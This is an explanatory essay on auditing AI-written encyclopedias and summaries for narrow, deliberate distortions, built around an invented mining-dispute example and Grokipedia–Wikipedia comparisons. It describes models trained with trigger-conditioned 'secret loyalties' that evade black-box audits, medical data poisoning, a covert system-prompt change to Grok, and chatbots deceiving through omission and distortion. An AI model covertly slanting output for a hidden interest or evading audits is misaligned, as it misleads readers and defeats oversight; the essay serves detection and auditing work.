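# Detecting narrow, targeted distortions in otherwise accurate AI-generated text

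## What a narrow targeted distortion is and why spot checks miss it

Language models now write encyclopedia articles, answers to search queries and news summaries. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025 and that its model Grok writes, had 5.9 million pages in its site map in 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare, quoted by Masnick (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* on the technology blog Techdirt. Readers can check only a tiny part of such a work, and most judge it by the few pages whose subject they know. This works tolerably well when errors could be anywhere, but badly when someone has chosen where to put them.

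A narrow targeted distortion is a deliberate departure from accuracy on one topic or interest in otherwise faithful content. The operator is whoever controls the AI system or its published output and could introduce the distortion. The auditor is anyone outside the operator's control who tries to find the distortion, such as a researcher, a regulator or a newspaper.

The running example is an invented AI encyclopedia with 1,000,000 articles. A mining company is in dispute with the villages below its dam, and the encyclopedia's operator has altered the 200 articles about that dispute to favour the company. The other 999,800 articles are as good as the model can make them.

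### What the definition leaves out

The word "deliberate" separates the distortion from the fluent false statements that language models produce without anyone intending them. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, describes an AI encyclopedia with many ordinary errors. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries from three AI browsers and reports that the source articles supported roughly 83% of the sentences. An unsupported sentence of this sort may help or hurt the mining company, but nobody intended either effect.

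Intent is also the part of the definition that an auditor cannot determine from the text. The Chinese model DeepSeek showed more bias about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what the make-up of its training data would predict. Even so, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) could not definitively separate intentional training from other explanations. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive queries in July 2025, and xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended. Even if such behaviour distorted the answers, it would be a narrow targeted distortion only if someone had arranged it. The text misleads its readers either way, but the remedy differs, because an operator who has made a mistake will usually correct it once an auditor points it out.

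General political slant is not a narrow distortion, because it spreads over a whole field. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this relation was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Posztos also in effect tested for a narrow interest by looking at Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group, America PAC, had spent money, and found no extra bias in their biographies. This is evidence against one particular kind of favouritism, but the test measured how conservative the author seemed, which omitting a lawsuit or changing a date might not affect.

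Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank general slant as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly prompting the model on politically sensitive topics. Those topics are unlikely to include a dispute over a dam, so the same tests would probably miss a distortion limited to that dispute.

Wholesale propaganda is also different because developers can deal with it in bulk when a whole outlet or subject carries the message. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million articles from state media, which in some languages make up a substantial share of all web text (up to 17.8% for Uyghur). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language training data by topic. The altered mining articles can't be dealt with this way because they are mixed in with accurate ones, in the same style and under the same name,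 which also makes them more credible.

### Forms and points of entry

The operator can favour the mine's owner in four ways.

| Form | Accurate article | Altered article |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fact | The dam released 4,000 cubic metres of waste. | The dam released 400 cubic metres of waste. |
| Omission | A court found that the company knew of the crack; the company has appealed. | The company has appealed against a court ruling. |
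| Loaded wording | Villagers blocked the road in protest. | Agitators held the road hostage. |
| Replaced source | The passage on lead in the river rests on the state inspector's measurements. | The passage rests on a report that the company paid for. |

Changing a fact is the simplest of these distortions to produce. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, includes articles in which a model has changed one key fact and kept the text natural. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), the instructions for a deliberately misleading assistant likewise include getting most details right and inserting one crucial false one. Omission is harder to catch because it leaves no false sentence behind. Whether readers notice loaded wording depends on what they know. In *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025), simplified Chinese answers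 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high contained terms aligned with Beijing's usage that people unfamiliar with Chinese political discourse would struggle to recognise. Checking only whether the cited document supports the sentence won't reveal a replaced source, because the replacement does support it.

Any of these can enter at several points. The earliest is the training data, the text from which a model first learns. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media already shape model outputs this way. An outsider can try it by publishing text on the open web, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that they cannot control whether the text passes the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Later training, in which developers refine the model on selected examples and ratings, gives an attacker more control. Most of the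 data for this stage are private, so the attacker generally needs a position inside the company, where they can also study the filters and write material to pass them.

Hidden instructions can distort a model's answers without any training. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of every user's request, usually out of the user's sight. On 14 May 2025, a change to Grok's prompt led it to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. People noticed quickly because Grok kept raising the subject. Far fewer people would have seen the effects of an instruction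 that applied only to questions about one mine.

Many systems also retrieve documents when they answer, and *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) warns that manipulators may target those sources as well as human audiences. Finally, someone can edit the text after the model has generated it, by hand or with a filter, much as editors did at Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out more generally that the same model can behave differently in use depending on its system prompt, retrieval sources, output filters and later processing. An encyclopedia can therefore contain distortions even if the model used to write it has none.

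Some of these routes work without the operator's consent. If the mining company plants web pages that the model then learns from or retrieves, the operator is a victim too, and the published articles may look exactly as they would if the operator had written them at the company's request.

### Why the average hardly moves

Reports on the quality of AI text usually give an average accuracy score. Suppose that sources support 83% of the sentences in every article, the rate for the browsers' news summaries, and that the operator then falsifies every sentence in the 200 mining articles. The encyclopedia's average falls from 83% to 0.9998 × 83%, or 82.983%. A sensible operator would falsify fewer sentences. If only one sentence in twenty in those articles turns from true to false, the average drops by a thousandth of a percentage point.

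Ordinary variation is much larger than either figure. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, the standard error (the typical gap between a sample's score and the true one) is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. That is about seventy times the effect of falsifying all 200 articles entirely. An honest product can differ from the overall score of 83% by even more. Microsoft's Edge, the most accurate of the three browsers, scored 88%.

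Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained language models to favour one politician under a private condition and to act as standard assistants otherwise. The condition triggered the behaviour about 70% of the time. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' word probabilities diverged from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats, where zero means identical. The training penalised departures from normal behaviour, but a careful operator would do the same.

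The average is also misleading because people look up particular topics. A journalist or judge who wants to know about the dam will read the altered pages, and for that reader the rate of distortion is close to 100%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes the related point that when offices across government rely on the same few models, subtle nudges add up to considerable power over what decision-makers see.

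### The arithmetic of random samples

A person who reads whole articles might notice what a score conceals, so spot checks look like the natural remedy. The sample must first contain an altered article, however, and the chance of that is easy to derive. Let p be the share of altered articles, here 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002. One article drawn at random is unaltered with probability 1 − p. Two independent draws are both unaltered with probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered article is therefore

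P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A sample of 1,000 articles, which would be a lot for human readers to check, gives P = 1 − 0.9998^1000, or 18%. A 50% chance takes about 3,500 articles. To reach 95%, the auditor needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9998, or about 15,000. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an approximation called the "rule of three", in which n is roughly 3/p at 95% confidence. Drawing without replacement improves the odds very slightly. The required sample grows quickly as the distortion narrows. If the operator had altered only 20 articles, the auditor would need to sample about 150,000.

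A clean sample limits how common altered articles are likely to be, but it does not show that there are none. *SignalCount* (2026) makes the same point about rare records in a database. An auditor who checks 1,000 articles and finds no alterations can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are altered. An encyclopedia of a million articles could still contain about 3,000 altered ones, enough to distort the coverage of fifteen mining disputes.

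All of this assumes that the reader recognises an altered article on sight. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) likewise caution that their calculations give the probability of selecting a bad item, which is the probability of detecting it only if the review then identifies the defect. If a reviewer spots the distortion in three out of ten altered articles, the effective p falls to 0.00006 and the required sample grows to about 50,000.

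Language models can now do much of the reading, so checking a large sample, or even the entire encyclopedia, may be feasible, but the altered articles would still be hard to pick out. A sample of 15,000 articles contains three altered ones on average. At twenty sentences per article and the browsers' error rate, it also contains about 51,000 unsupported sentences that nobody planted, and a checker that flags them all will overwhelm the auditor with false alarms. Random sampling works well against widespread manipulation, as Karamuk and colleagues show. An auditor who inspects a tenth of a collection will find at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but will find a single bad item only 10% of the time. The mining articles are hard to find because they are such a small share of the encyclopedia. An auditor who already suspected the mine would not need a sample, because the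 first article they read on the dispute would be an altered one.

### What the auditor can see

What an auditor can do beyond sampling depends on their access to the system. An auditor with black-box access can only query the system and observe its outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the intermediate computations behind a given answer). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. Full white-box access is typically limited to the company's own teams, while outside researchers often have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The auditor of a finished encyclopedia may have only the published pages, with no way to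 query the model that wrote them.

More access to a model generally helps auditors, but how much depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model each could access. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than seeing the model's internals for estimating a classifier's unfairness between two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

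Investigators also need access to the place where the distortion entered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Possible causes include tainted training examples, a corrupted document in the retrieval store and an instruction hidden in a prompt. The firm can compare logs, prompts and retrieved documents but cannot open the model. The model's provider can test the training examples. A regulator who sees only outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and reaches a less certain conclusion than either. By the same reasoning, if an employee of the encyclopedia rewrote the 200 mining articles after the model had finished with them, even a perfect examination of the model's weights would not reveal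 the change.

Four approaches try to improve on random spot checks. Auditors can compare the AI text with a reference they trust, or study the pattern of changes for signs of who made them and why. They can examine the model as they would for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Or they can press for an open production process, so that outsiders can see the instructions, sources and edits behind a text. The approaches differ in whether an auditor can tell a deliberate distortion from ordinary error or open slant, whether the auditor must know beforehand which topic to check, and whether an audit still works once the operator has learned of it and adapted.

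## The case for comparing AI text with a trusted reference

A distortion can mislead readers only if it appears in the published text, so a good enough comparison of that text with the facts will reveal it. This is the main argument for checking AI text against a reference text, which can be any text or body of facts, such as another encyclopedia, a database or a set of court records. The auditor needs no access to the model or help from the operator, and does not have to guess how or at what stage the operator introduced the distortion.

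A program can also compare every article with the reference, whereas a spot check covers so few that it will probably miss rare alterations. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the encyclopedia at its launch, within three days in October 2025 and compared them with a copy of Wikipedia from the same week. An auditor who did this with the invented encyclopedia would have all 200 altered articles in the comparison, but would still need to tell them apart from the other 999,800.

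The evidence is also easy for others to check. If one text gives 4,000 cubic metres and the other 400, a journalist or a judge can look up the inspector's report instead of trusting the auditor's software. The auditor can point out the error without first establishing what anyone intended. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside observers cannot yet measure whether a model knowingly chose to deceive, but can see what happened to each fact when the text was written.

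### Three methods on one sentence

In the sentence on the dam's waste, the operator has changed 4,000 cubic metres to 400 and replaced a citation of the state inspector with a citation of a report that the company paid for. An auditor can compare the two versions coarsely or finely.

The coarsest method is embedding similarity, a score for closeness in meaning. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two passages, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

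cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the passages have little in common. Had the operator replaced the account of the spill with a paragraph about the company's scholarships, the score would have dropped sharply. Deleting one zero leaves the subject and almost every word as they were, so the score stays near 1. Embeddings are better suited to finding passages that someone has rewritten, and to pairing up the passages that a finer method should then examine.

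An auditor can compare the sources cited in the two articles without considering the wording, by listing the references in both, sorting them by type, reliability or political leaning, and looking for shifts. Here a corporate source has replaced a government one, and the comparison would detect this even if the sentence were otherwise identical. It would miss a changed figure if the operator had left the inspector's citation in place. A single company report also isn't very conspicuous. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) found in *Epistemic Substitution* that corporate and commercial sources supplied 19% of the citations in Grokipedia's average science or technology article, against 11% in Wikipedia's.

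The most fine-grained method is a claim-level check, which splits a text into single factual statements and tests each one. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) uses a typical procedure. A language model extracts up to ten self-contained claims from an article. A search then gathers evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so the article's claims cannot influence the evidence. Finally, the model labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. If the reference gives 4,000 cubic metres, the altered sentence is labelled refuted, whatever source the operator has attached to it. If the reference does not include the volume, the sentence is labelled as lacking sufficient evidence, and the auditor still does not know whether the volume is correct.

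Saeed and Razniewski checked ten claims per article to estimate an encyclopedia's accuracy. Ten are enough for that purpose but too few to rely on for finding one altered sentence. The Grokipedia articles they checked averaged 7,376 words, so most of the statements went untested. An auditor looking for narrow distortions would have to extract every claim.

### Following each fact into the text

Checking every claim in the article cannot reveal that the court's finding about the crack is missing, because the sentence that remains is true. To notice the omission, the auditor has to start with the facts in the reference and look for each one in the AI text.

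DECOR compares a chatbot's answer with the material the chatbot had available. Cai and colleagues based it on Information Manipulation Theory, which holds that people who deceive seldom lie outright and more often mishandle true information. A language model first splits the material into single facts. It weights each fact 1 if it is background, 2 if it affects how a reader interprets the answer, and 3 if the main claims depend on it. A second model then looks for each fact in the answer and scores how far the answer omits it, distorts it, deflects attention from it or obscures it with vague language. Each of these four scores can be 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, and a fact that the answer has kept intact gets 0 on all of them.

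Applied to the mining articles, the scores might look like this.

| Fact in the reference | Altered article | Weight | Omitted | Distorted | Deflected | Obscured | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court found that the company knew of the crack. | "a court ruling" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.415 |
| The company has appealed. | kept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dam released 4,000 cubic metres of waste. | "400 cubic metres" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

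The overall deception index is the weighted average of the last column, or (3 × 0.415 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.25) / 8, which is about 0.25.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 scenarios in which a chatbot had a motive to mislead, such as a financial adviser under pressure to misrepresent a risk. Two experts labelled each answer as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the auditing model, DECOR reached an AUROC of 0.935. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the answer was deceptive gave 0.899, and the best rival method gave 0.931. Across fifteen auditing models, DECOR's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 0.974. Without the weights, DECOR's score fell to 0.910, and when the researchers also stopped splitting the material into facts, it fell to 0.891, slightly below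 asking GPT-4o directly. In a smaller test of 47 conversations of up to ten rounds, DECOR reached only 0.654, although it still beat the alternatives.

Auditing an encyclopedia would be harder than these tests. The chatbot's material in the tests serves as a relevant and correct reference, but an auditor of the mining articles would first have to find one. Deceptive answers were also common in the tests, while only one in 5,000 encyclopedia articles is altered. If the scores of honest and deceptive texts followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.935 that caught 90% of the deceptive texts would also flag roughly one honest text in five. The auditor would then find 180 altered articles, mixed in with nearly 200,000 false alarms.

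Long articles also dilute the index. If the article had also kept 97 other facts of weight 2 intact, the index for the table would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. An auditor would do better to ignore the index and read the list of important facts that the article mishandled.

The reference can be a database instead of prose if a field has organised its knowledge in one. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack in which someone replaces part of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) made the models more likely to propagate medical errors. The corrupted models still matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so average scores again failed to reveal the problem. To check the models' output against established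 facts, the researchers broke each answer into statements of the form "this drug treats that disease" and looked them up in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them. This screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%, implying that about four in five alarms were correct.

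The result depended heavily on the database. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the knowledge graph held 416,302 relations among 21,706 concepts. The researchers also tried a well-known medical vocabulary with few links between concepts, which did not connect appendicitis with surgery to remove the appendix. A screen built on that vocabulary would have recognised only about 11% of true relations and flagged most accurate medical statements. A knowledge graph is unlikely to exist for a dispute over one dam, so the auditor would have to assemble the facts from inspection reports and court files.

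### What comparisons with Grokipedia found

Grokipedia lets researchers try these methods on a real encyclopedia, because almost every article at its launch had a Wikipedia article with the same title. xAI was open about wanting to depart from Wikipedia, saying it would "purge out the propaganda" and provide "truthful" entries (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*). Musk also promised that Grokipedia would far exceed Wikipedia in "breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*). Differences between the two are therefore expected and do not prove hidden distortion. Posztos's comparison of politicians' biographies and the audit by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*) likewise concern ideological slant across a whole field.

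Triedman and Mantzarlis wanted to track individual edits, but Grokipedia does not run on the software that records them on Wikipedia, so they used embeddings instead. They split every article into passages of 250 tokens, each sharing 100 tokens with the next, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would usually appear whole in another. They then matched each passage to the most similar one in the other encyclopedia's article and averaged the similarity scores.

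About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These had a mean similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. However, articles without the notice were not always newly written. One, on an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's text down to the error "Commissioned on 1996".

On 2,056 topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, mean similarity was 0.73, against 0.82 elsewhere. A little under half of this gap arises because Grok rewrote controversial articles more often, so the whole gap should not be read as a measure of slant. Of the controversial articles, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. If controversial articles with and without the notice had been as similar to Wikipedia as their counterparts on other topics, their mean would have been about 0.78. The rest of the gap arises because Grok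 changed controversial articles more when it rewrote them.

An article with a low score may be better or worse than the original. Wikipedia's entry on the actress Ellen David consisted largely of one very long sentence listing her films, and Grokipedia replaced it with a readable summary and a table. But in its entry on masculism, Grokipedia replaced scholars' criticism of the movement with the statement that the movement's core claims rest on "verifiable statistics". Triedman and Mantzarlis read a few such entries and suspected an ideological bent in the instructions to Grok, but they considered their sample far too small to establish one.

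The sources gave the researchers more information. They used a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate often-discussed sources, the worst of which are "blacklisted".

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
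| The same, for articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. It also cited 1,050 publicly shared conversations between X users and Grok. One of these, which began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, was the source for a sentence near the top of Verhofstadt's article. Similarity scores could not have shown that a conversation started by a user's leading question can become a source for an encyclopedia article.

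A list made by Wikipedia's editors will naturally favour Wikipedia, and Triedman discloses part-time work for a commercial arm of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia. The pair therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings, and got a similar result. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

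Mohammadi and Yasseri compared fewer articles but used more measures. They started from the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia, and scored each pair on eight kinds of similarity, from shared phrases to style. The eight scores rose and fell together so closely that a single combined scale captured 94% of the variation. The pairs fell into two groups on that scale. The Grokipedia article closely resembled Wikipedia's in 34% of pairs and diverged from it in 66%. The researchers then placed the news outlets cited in each article on a left-to-right political scale, using data on who shares those outlets on social media. In the divergent group, Grokipedia's news sources leaned further right on average than Wikipedia's. The shift was strongest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

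The average leaves out a good deal, because many articles moved to the left and Grokipedia's most-cited news sources remained mostly left-leaning. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) quotes Yasseri describing the outcome as a patchwork, with some content copied and some reinterpreted. This is encouraging for comparison as a method, because the study found a change that affected some subjects and not others. But it divided all knowledge into fourteen topics. If the 200 mining articles were grouped with thousands of others on business and infrastructure, they would barely affect that topic's average.

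The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. An earlier study by the same team, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), compared 1,811 article pairs, found an average semantic similarity of about 0.82, and described Grokipedia as an echo of Wikipedia. The larger study put two thirds of its pairs in the divergent group.

Academic sources show the same problem. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the hundred that Grokipedia cited most, and only two among Wikipedia's top hundred, which makes Grokipedia look more scholarly. Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles, collected in September 2026, and found that the academic share was about 2.7 times higher on Wikipedia. They classified each citation by the work cited rather than the website hosting it, so a scholarly book that Wikipedia links through Google Books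 counts as academic. The studies also used different articles and versions of Grokipedia, so the classification may not explain the whole reversal. An auditor who reports that a company's favoured sources make up a larger share of citations should show that the result holds when the sources are classified differently.

### A single changed word

Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that a similarity score can miss one word that changes how readers interpret an event, or a switch from active to passive voice. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* includes a similar warning about selective omissions and subtle shifts in rhetoric. This objection is serious because a careful operator will make exactly these changes. In the study of all 883,858 articles, a Grokipedia article without the adaptation notice typically scored 0.77 against Wikipedia, so the altered mining articles would not stand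 out if they scored the same.

Defenders of comparison can answer that similarity is used only to pair up passages, and that a claim-level check then compares each pair closely enough to catch a missing zero. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Saeed and Razniewski put the cost of generating their encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles at roughly $3,500, and having a cheap model read a million articles should be affordable too.

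Loaded wording has to be checked separately from the accuracy of claims. Saeed and Razniewski asked models to write about the same subjects as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author and a conservative author. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used 5.6 more words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" per 1,000 tokens than the conservative ones. Yet for any given model and topic, the accuracy of the claims differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between the three roles. A claim-level check would have rated all of these articles about equally good.

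Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, extracted from each article a network of who does what to whom, and separately measured the language of praise and conflict in the opening sections. The networks were largely the same in both encyclopedias, but the evaluative language differed for some topics. Similarly, "villagers blocked the road" and "agitators held the road hostage" describe the same event but express different judgements of it.

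Finer checks bring back the problem of false alarms. When Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from Grokipedia's versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, Wikipedia supported 79.1% of them, refuted 1.8% and left 19.1% unresolved. At that rate, an encyclopedia of a million articles with twenty claims each would contain about 360,000 refuted claims. An operator who falsified one claim in each of the 200 mining articles would add 200 to that total.

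Grouping the claims by subject makes those 200 visible. Among the 4,000 claims in the mining articles, ordinary error would produce about 72 that are refuted, give or take 8. The planted falsehoods raise the count to about 270, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The auditor could run the same count for every subject in the encyclopedia, but this works only if the groups are narrow. In a group of 20,000 business articles, ordinary error would produce about 7,200 refuted claims, give or take 84, and an extra 200 would be easy to overlook.

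The calculation assumes that ordinary errors are spread evenly, but some subjects are harder than others. Saeed and Razniewski's results for their own encyclopedia are reassuring, because the share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted never exceeded 2%, even as the share it could not settle rose from 4% for central subjects to 43% for obscure ones. Contradictions are therefore a steadier signal than a lack of support. However, they appear only where the reference contains the fact in question, and they count as evidence only if the reference is right.

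### Which reference to trust

An auditor who treats every departure from Wikipedia as a fault assumes that Wikipedia is correct. Musk's company xAI built Grokipedia on the opposite assumption, and historians have criticised Wikipedia too. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) accuse a small group of committed editors of steering the English Wikipedia towards a nationalist version of Polish history. They say the articles play down Polish antisemitism, exaggerate how much Poles did to rescue Jews and overstate Jewish collaboration with the Nazis, and that other editors tried and failed to correct this. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 pages where editors discuss and settle disputes, and interviewed editors.

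If they are right, Wikipedia itself contains something close to a narrow targeted distortion. An AI encyclopedia that copied the disputed articles would then score almost perfectly when compared with Wikipedia, while one that followed the historians would look suspicious. Of the 1,000 article pairs that Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared, the pair on the Holocaust is among those whose sources differ most in type. Their measure covers only the kinds of source each encyclopedia relies on, so it cannot show which one treats the subject better.

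A reference may also lack the relevant information or be out of date. Saeed and Razniewski sampled 1,000 random articles from the encyclopedia they had GPT-5-mini write, and Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of the subjects. An obscure subject, such as a little-known dam, could easily be missing. If a court ruled last week and the reference dates from last month, the comparison will mark an accurate sentence about the ruling as unsupported, or as refuted if the reference still describes the case as undecided.

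A reference can be useful without being right. Many Grokipedia articles started as Wikipedia articles, so the differences show what Grok or its operator changed, whichever version is better. Someone who distrusts Wikipedia can accept that list of changes and still argue that each one is an improvement. People can use the list to find passages worth investigating, but they need further evidence to decide which version is right. Grabowski and Klein made their case against Wikipedia in much the same way, by comparing its articles with historical scholarship, a reference they trust more.

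The further evidence can come from several references. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against Wikipedia and then separately against 133 selected websites, including those of governments, academic publishers and news agencies. They excluded Wikipedia and its copies from the second search. Grokipedia's share of refuted claims was 1.8% when checked against Wikipedia and 1.7% when checked against the other sites. Their own encyclopedia did better than Grokipedia in both checks, although its wording was much less similar to Wikipedia's than Grokipedia's was. A critic who rejects Wikipedia as a reference would therefore have to explain why the other sites led to the same ranking.

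Using several references helps only if they are independent. If two references each get a fact wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will get it wrong only 0.25% of the time. If one copied the other, the copy adds nothing. Official sources are not necessarily independent. Grabowski and Klein describe how Poland's state institute for historical memory, with more than 2,500 employees, took on the goal of clearing the country's reputation. An auditor who used both Wikipedia and the institute's publications would have had two references with the same slant.

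For the dam, the auditor might consult the inspector's measurements, the court's judgment, the villagers' water tests and the company's filings to its investors. These parties have different interests, so if they all put the spill at about 4,000 cubic metres and the article puts it at 400, the auditor does not have to trust any one of them to conclude that the article is wrong. If they disagree, the auditor can check whether the article reports the disagreement or gives only the company's side. Comparison fails when only one party has measured anything. If the inspector never visited and the company's report is the only account of the spill, comparing the article with that report will not reveal a false figure that the article copied from it.

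## The case for studying the pattern of changes

An auditor who compared the mining articles with a good reference would find about 270 refuted claims, of which about 200 are planted and 70 are ordinary errors. The auditor can't tell which kind a claim is by looking at it alone. A missing zero may be a slip, and a model may call villagers agitators because it was trained on too many press releases. But the auditor can count how many of the errors favour the company. If ordinary errors help the company as often as they hurt it, about 35 of the 70 will favour it, as will all 200 planted ones, for a total of about 235. If all 270 were ordinary errors, only about 135 would favour it, give or take 8.

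Edit forensics means inferring who changed a text, and why, from the timing, topic, sources and wording of the changes. The basic argument for it is that an operator can make each change small and easy to defend, but will find it much harder to make hundreds of them without leaving a pattern. To shift readers' view of one dispute, the operator must alter articles about that dispute, mostly in one direction, and needs some way of making the changes.

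Edit forensics can also work when the company's report is the only account of the spill and there is nothing to compare it with. An auditor who has the earlier versions can still see that dozens of articles switched to the company's figures in the same week.

A recent Wikipedia case shows why it matters to look at an edit alongside related ones. On 21 September 2026, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the section on the political positions of Amish Shah, a Democrat running for Congress in Arizona, and deleted a description of him as a "moderate Democrat". On its own, this could be an honest disagreement. But Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* that nine accounts targeted five swing districts during the midterm elections. Honest disagreement is a much less likely explanation when nine accounts push candidates' articles the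 same way in close races.

Small changes appeal to manipulators because people overlook them. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) is about a communications firm that paid an editor to clean up the pages of prominent clients. Citizen Lab researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that blatant changes are easy to identify, whereas hardly noticeable ones make a narrative seem credible. But a small edit is hard to notice only when someone reads it by itself.

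### Tracing edits to organisations and accounts

Researchers developed these methods on Wikipedia because it keeps every version of every article and records the time and account for each edit. For many years it also published the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and large organisations often own blocks of them.

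In 2007 Virgil Griffith, a Caltech graduate student, used these addresses to build a tool called WikiScanner. *See Who's Editing Wikipedia* (Borland, 2007) describes how he downloaded the entire encyclopedia, extracted the edits by people who had not logged in, and looked up who owned each address. The resulting database linked 34.4 million edits to 2.6 million organisations and individuals.

Some of the edits it exposed were crude. In November 2005, someone using an IP address at the offices of Diebold, a maker of voting machines, deleted 15 paragraphs from the article on the company, including a whole section of criticism. Another contributor quickly restored them. The edits from Wal-Mart were closer to a narrow, targeted distortion. They often left criticism in place, but one replaced a sentence saying the company paid less than other retailers with one saying it paid nearly double the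 minimum wage. A claim-level check might well pass the new sentence, because both statements can be true.

But most of the edits were innocuous. One from the CIA's network dealt with song lyrics in an episode of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. An organisation's address is therefore weak evidence unless the topic and direction of the edits also match the organisation's interests. An address also doesn't identify a person. When WikiScanner linked 126 edits to the Australian prime minister's department, the head of the department replied that another customer of the same internet provider had made them.

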